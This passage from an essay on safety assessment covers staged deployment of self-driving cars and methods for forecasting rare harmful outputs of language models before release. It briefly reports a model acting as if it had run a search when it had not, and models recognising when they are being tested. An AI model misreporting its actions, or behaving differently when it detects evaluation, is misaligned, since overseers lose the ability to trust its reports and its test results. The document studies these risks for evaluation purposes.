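*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale deployment can provide enough data to resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. The paper proposes combining testing with engineering rigour, feedback after release and a strong safety culture. Bishop and others call staged deployment "confidence bootstrapping". According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle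 Software*, they use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. The manufacturer can keep the early stages small while safe operation raises the bound.

How much staging helps depends on when failures are likely to occur. The next table divides the assessor's 1 per cent risk over the next million trials into three stages for two of the priors, each at its tipping point.

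| Stage (total trials completed) | 9% on "cannot fail", the rest uniform | 97% on "cannot fail", the rest uniform over log p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.34% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.009% | 0.34% |

Close supervision during the next 9,000 trials would cover 90 per cent of the risk under the first prior, but only a third under the second. Staging limits how many failures occur before someone stops the system, so it works well for harms that society can tolerate once. It does not reduce the chance that a system which completes all the stages fails at some point. For an irreversible catastrophe, the early stages therefore have to make the harm impossible or much smaller, for example by restricting what the system can do.

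Automated vehicles may also change between stages. Zhao and colleagues expect them to improve with driving experience but argue against basing safety decisions directly on an extrapolated trend in disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to a human.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed models answer billions a day. Angell and colleagues showed how much a short test can miss by giving five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

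Sampling on that scale is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But if the altered model almost never produces some kind of harm, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low, much as a posterior sampler can miss a dangerous theory. The method also needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge of harm, which can make mistakes.

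Small changes in wording had large effects. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, one paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. An estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to the risk when a model is in use, and developers need to know how risk varies across queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskier ones expected in a larger deployment. They estimate the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p). They then assume that, among the riskiest queries,

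ln(share of queries scoring above s) = c × s + d

where c and d are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries can thus give a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, the straight-line method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The difference was larger for forecasts of how often a query would exceed a given risk. There, the average error on a logarithmic scale was about sixfold with the straight line and between 2,000- and 11,000-fold with the log-normal curve. Both methods used the same test data, so the difference came from the assumed shape of the tail.

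Ten points cannot show that the line stays straight far beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked it for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. They think the line could stay straight for billions of queries, but checking that directly before release is impractical.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do not assume a shape for the tail. Their method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeats this until the responses reach the target level. If one prompt in ten passes each of three successive thresholds, the estimated probability is one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured excessive length and repetition, not harm. They generated the prompts from a random distribution based on another model's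 vocabulary, and changing that model changed the estimates substantially. They warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

### Whether testing resembles use

Exact intervals and confidence sequences avoid a prior over failure rates, but they still assume that the trials represent later use. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of use never arose in the 1,000 clean trials. The system could fail every time in that 1 per cent, so the prior-free limit rises from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. To justify a lower limit, the assessor needs a belief about the untested use, which reintroduces a prior. A hazard that nobody has identified may also be missing from the description of what to test.

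OpenAI researchers tried to make tests more representative by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, replaced its last response with one from the model awaiting release, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They used these counts to forecast the rates after release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

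On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better for 11 of the 20 categories, including most of those whose rates changed by at least half. In the worst case, the researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not fix.

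Their comparison of forecasts with outcomes also uses a prior. They use the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior to avoid dividing by zero when a category has no cases, but they use raw counts for their main statistical tests.

Language models can also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each traditional evaluation and 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. But a million replayed conversations have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, and old conversations may never prompt a model to use a new ability. The researchers therefore also recommend tests aimed at rare, severe failures. For vehicles, Betschinske and colleagues found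 no method that could fully replace field testing, and ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring after release and to check whether their original risk estimate was accurate.
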